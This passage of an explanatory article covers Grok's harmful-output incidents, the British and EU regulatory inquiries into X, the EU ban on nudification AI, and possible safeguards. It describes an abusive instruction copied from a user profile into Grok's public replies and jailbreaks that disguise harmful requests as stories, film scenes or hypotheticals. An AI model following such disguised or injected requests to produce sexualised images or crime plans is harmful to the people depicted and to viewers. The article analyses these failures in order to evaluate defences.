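After the August profile incident, X deleted posts and banned some of the accounts, but IBTimes UK found no announced change to Grok. Deleting the posts limited the damage but didn't fix the weakness. xAI had responded more broadly to earlier incidents by publishing Grok's system prompts and introducing 24-hour monitoring. Publishing the prompts could help outsiders notice a bad change to the operator's instructions, but would do little about a harmful sentence in someone's profile.

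Vergnolle argues that the company behind Grok chose to remove guardrails or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The service had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in the last quarter of that year. A team that small would struggle to test new features and respond to new attacks at the same time, though staff numbers don't determine how safe a model is.

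### The British inquiry

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, a British law that requires platforms to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. As of its 14 October update, the case was still open and Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law.

The law treats public and private answers differently. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*, a law firm's summary, explains that AI-generated content shared by users on a social platform counts as user-generated content, just as a person's post does. But a chatbot falls outside the UK's Online Safety Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Ofcom has said that gaps in the Act prevented it from investigating the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok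 service. A harmful picture could therefore come under the investigation if Grok made it on X, but not if Grok made it in the standalone service and nobody posted it.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks technology regulation, Ofcom announced a behavioural audit in February as part of the case. Its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok. This is a good way to find out what a system allows because it doesn't rely on the company's description or on user reports.

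In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, complaints and reporting. It stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from legal but harmful content after X fixed the problem with age-gated pornography. Ofcom made no finding on those duties and could return to them.

If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X has failed to meet its remaining duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

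### The European inquiries and the new ban

The European Commission opened its investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service, and whether it submitted a risk report before launching functions with a critical effect on those risks (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open on 3 December.

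By then, X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok or assessed it as a risk. She studied the legal and technical links between the two services and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have included it in the reports. Her argument seems persuasive for Grok's public replies, because they appear on X itself. It may be harder to apply to a separate app whose images reach X only when someone uploads them.

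On 19 September 2025, the Commission had already sent X questions that covered a different Grok incident, the antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. That December, it fined X €120 million for a deceptive system of blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive, and blocking researchers' access to public data. The fine wasn't for anything Grok had written, but the data access violation is relevant because outsiders need public data to count harmful posts.

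Fines under this law are rare. *Soziale Medien*, a December 2026 report in the German newspaper inSüdthüringen, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach but only three companies fined, including X. The Commission says its decisions have to stand up in court. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images made with Grok, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*.

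Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images of identifiable people. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has asked Meta, Google and Apple how they prevent such apps from spreading through their services.

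The ban directly addresses permissive design, but jailbreaks could still affect how it works. The ban lets providers offer a system if it has "adequate technical safeguards" against making this material. Suppose a system refuses every plain request, but one disguised request in 20 succeeds. Whether its safeguards are adequate might depend on how much skill the disguise takes and how quickly the provider responds to new disguises. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, which could make the standard clearer.

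### Which measures would stop a readable jailbreak?

The surest way to deal with permissive design is to stop the system from producing harmful output. If a filter checks the finished image, it can apply a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing whether the user asks plainly or describes a scene from a film. Text is harder to filter because a robbery plan written as dialogue has no equally simple feature to detect.

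Subscriptions and account bans don't affect the model, but they may deter users who care about losing an account, whatever kind of prompt they use. However, a ban depends on someone noticing the misuse, and people are less likely to complain about a story that looks harmless than about an obviously abusive picture.

Risk assessments could cover both problems, but a company would have to test them separately. It would use plain requests to find out what the system allows, and requests set in stories, research projects and hypothetical situations to find out whether a user can get around a refusal. Neither Ofcom's page on its case nor the Commission's announcement mentions the second kind of test. That is understandable, because users don't need a story if the system will undress people in images when simply asked.

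The most promising measure for public replies is probably to check the prompt, the surrounding posts and the finished answer together before anyone sees the answer. A private chatbot usually displays its answer as it writes, but a public reply can wait a few seconds. The check could catch abuse copied from a profile and harmful content inside a story.

The platform could also set a stricter threshold in public. Let $c$ be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless reply, $h$ the harm to each viewer of a harmful one, and $V$ the number of viewers. If $p$ is the probability that a reply is harmful, blocking it is better when

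$$p > \frac{c}{c + Vh}.$$

If $c$ and $h$ are equal, the threshold is 50% for one viewer but only 1% for 99 viewers. This calculation leaves out harm to the person a post is about, which would justify even more caution. However, such a low threshold means blocking many harmless replies about war films and crime novels.

A platform could reduce that drawback by moving doubtful answers into a private chat. This would protect other readers from an abusive reply, but it wouldn't help if the user had asked for a plan for a real crime, because they would still get the plan.
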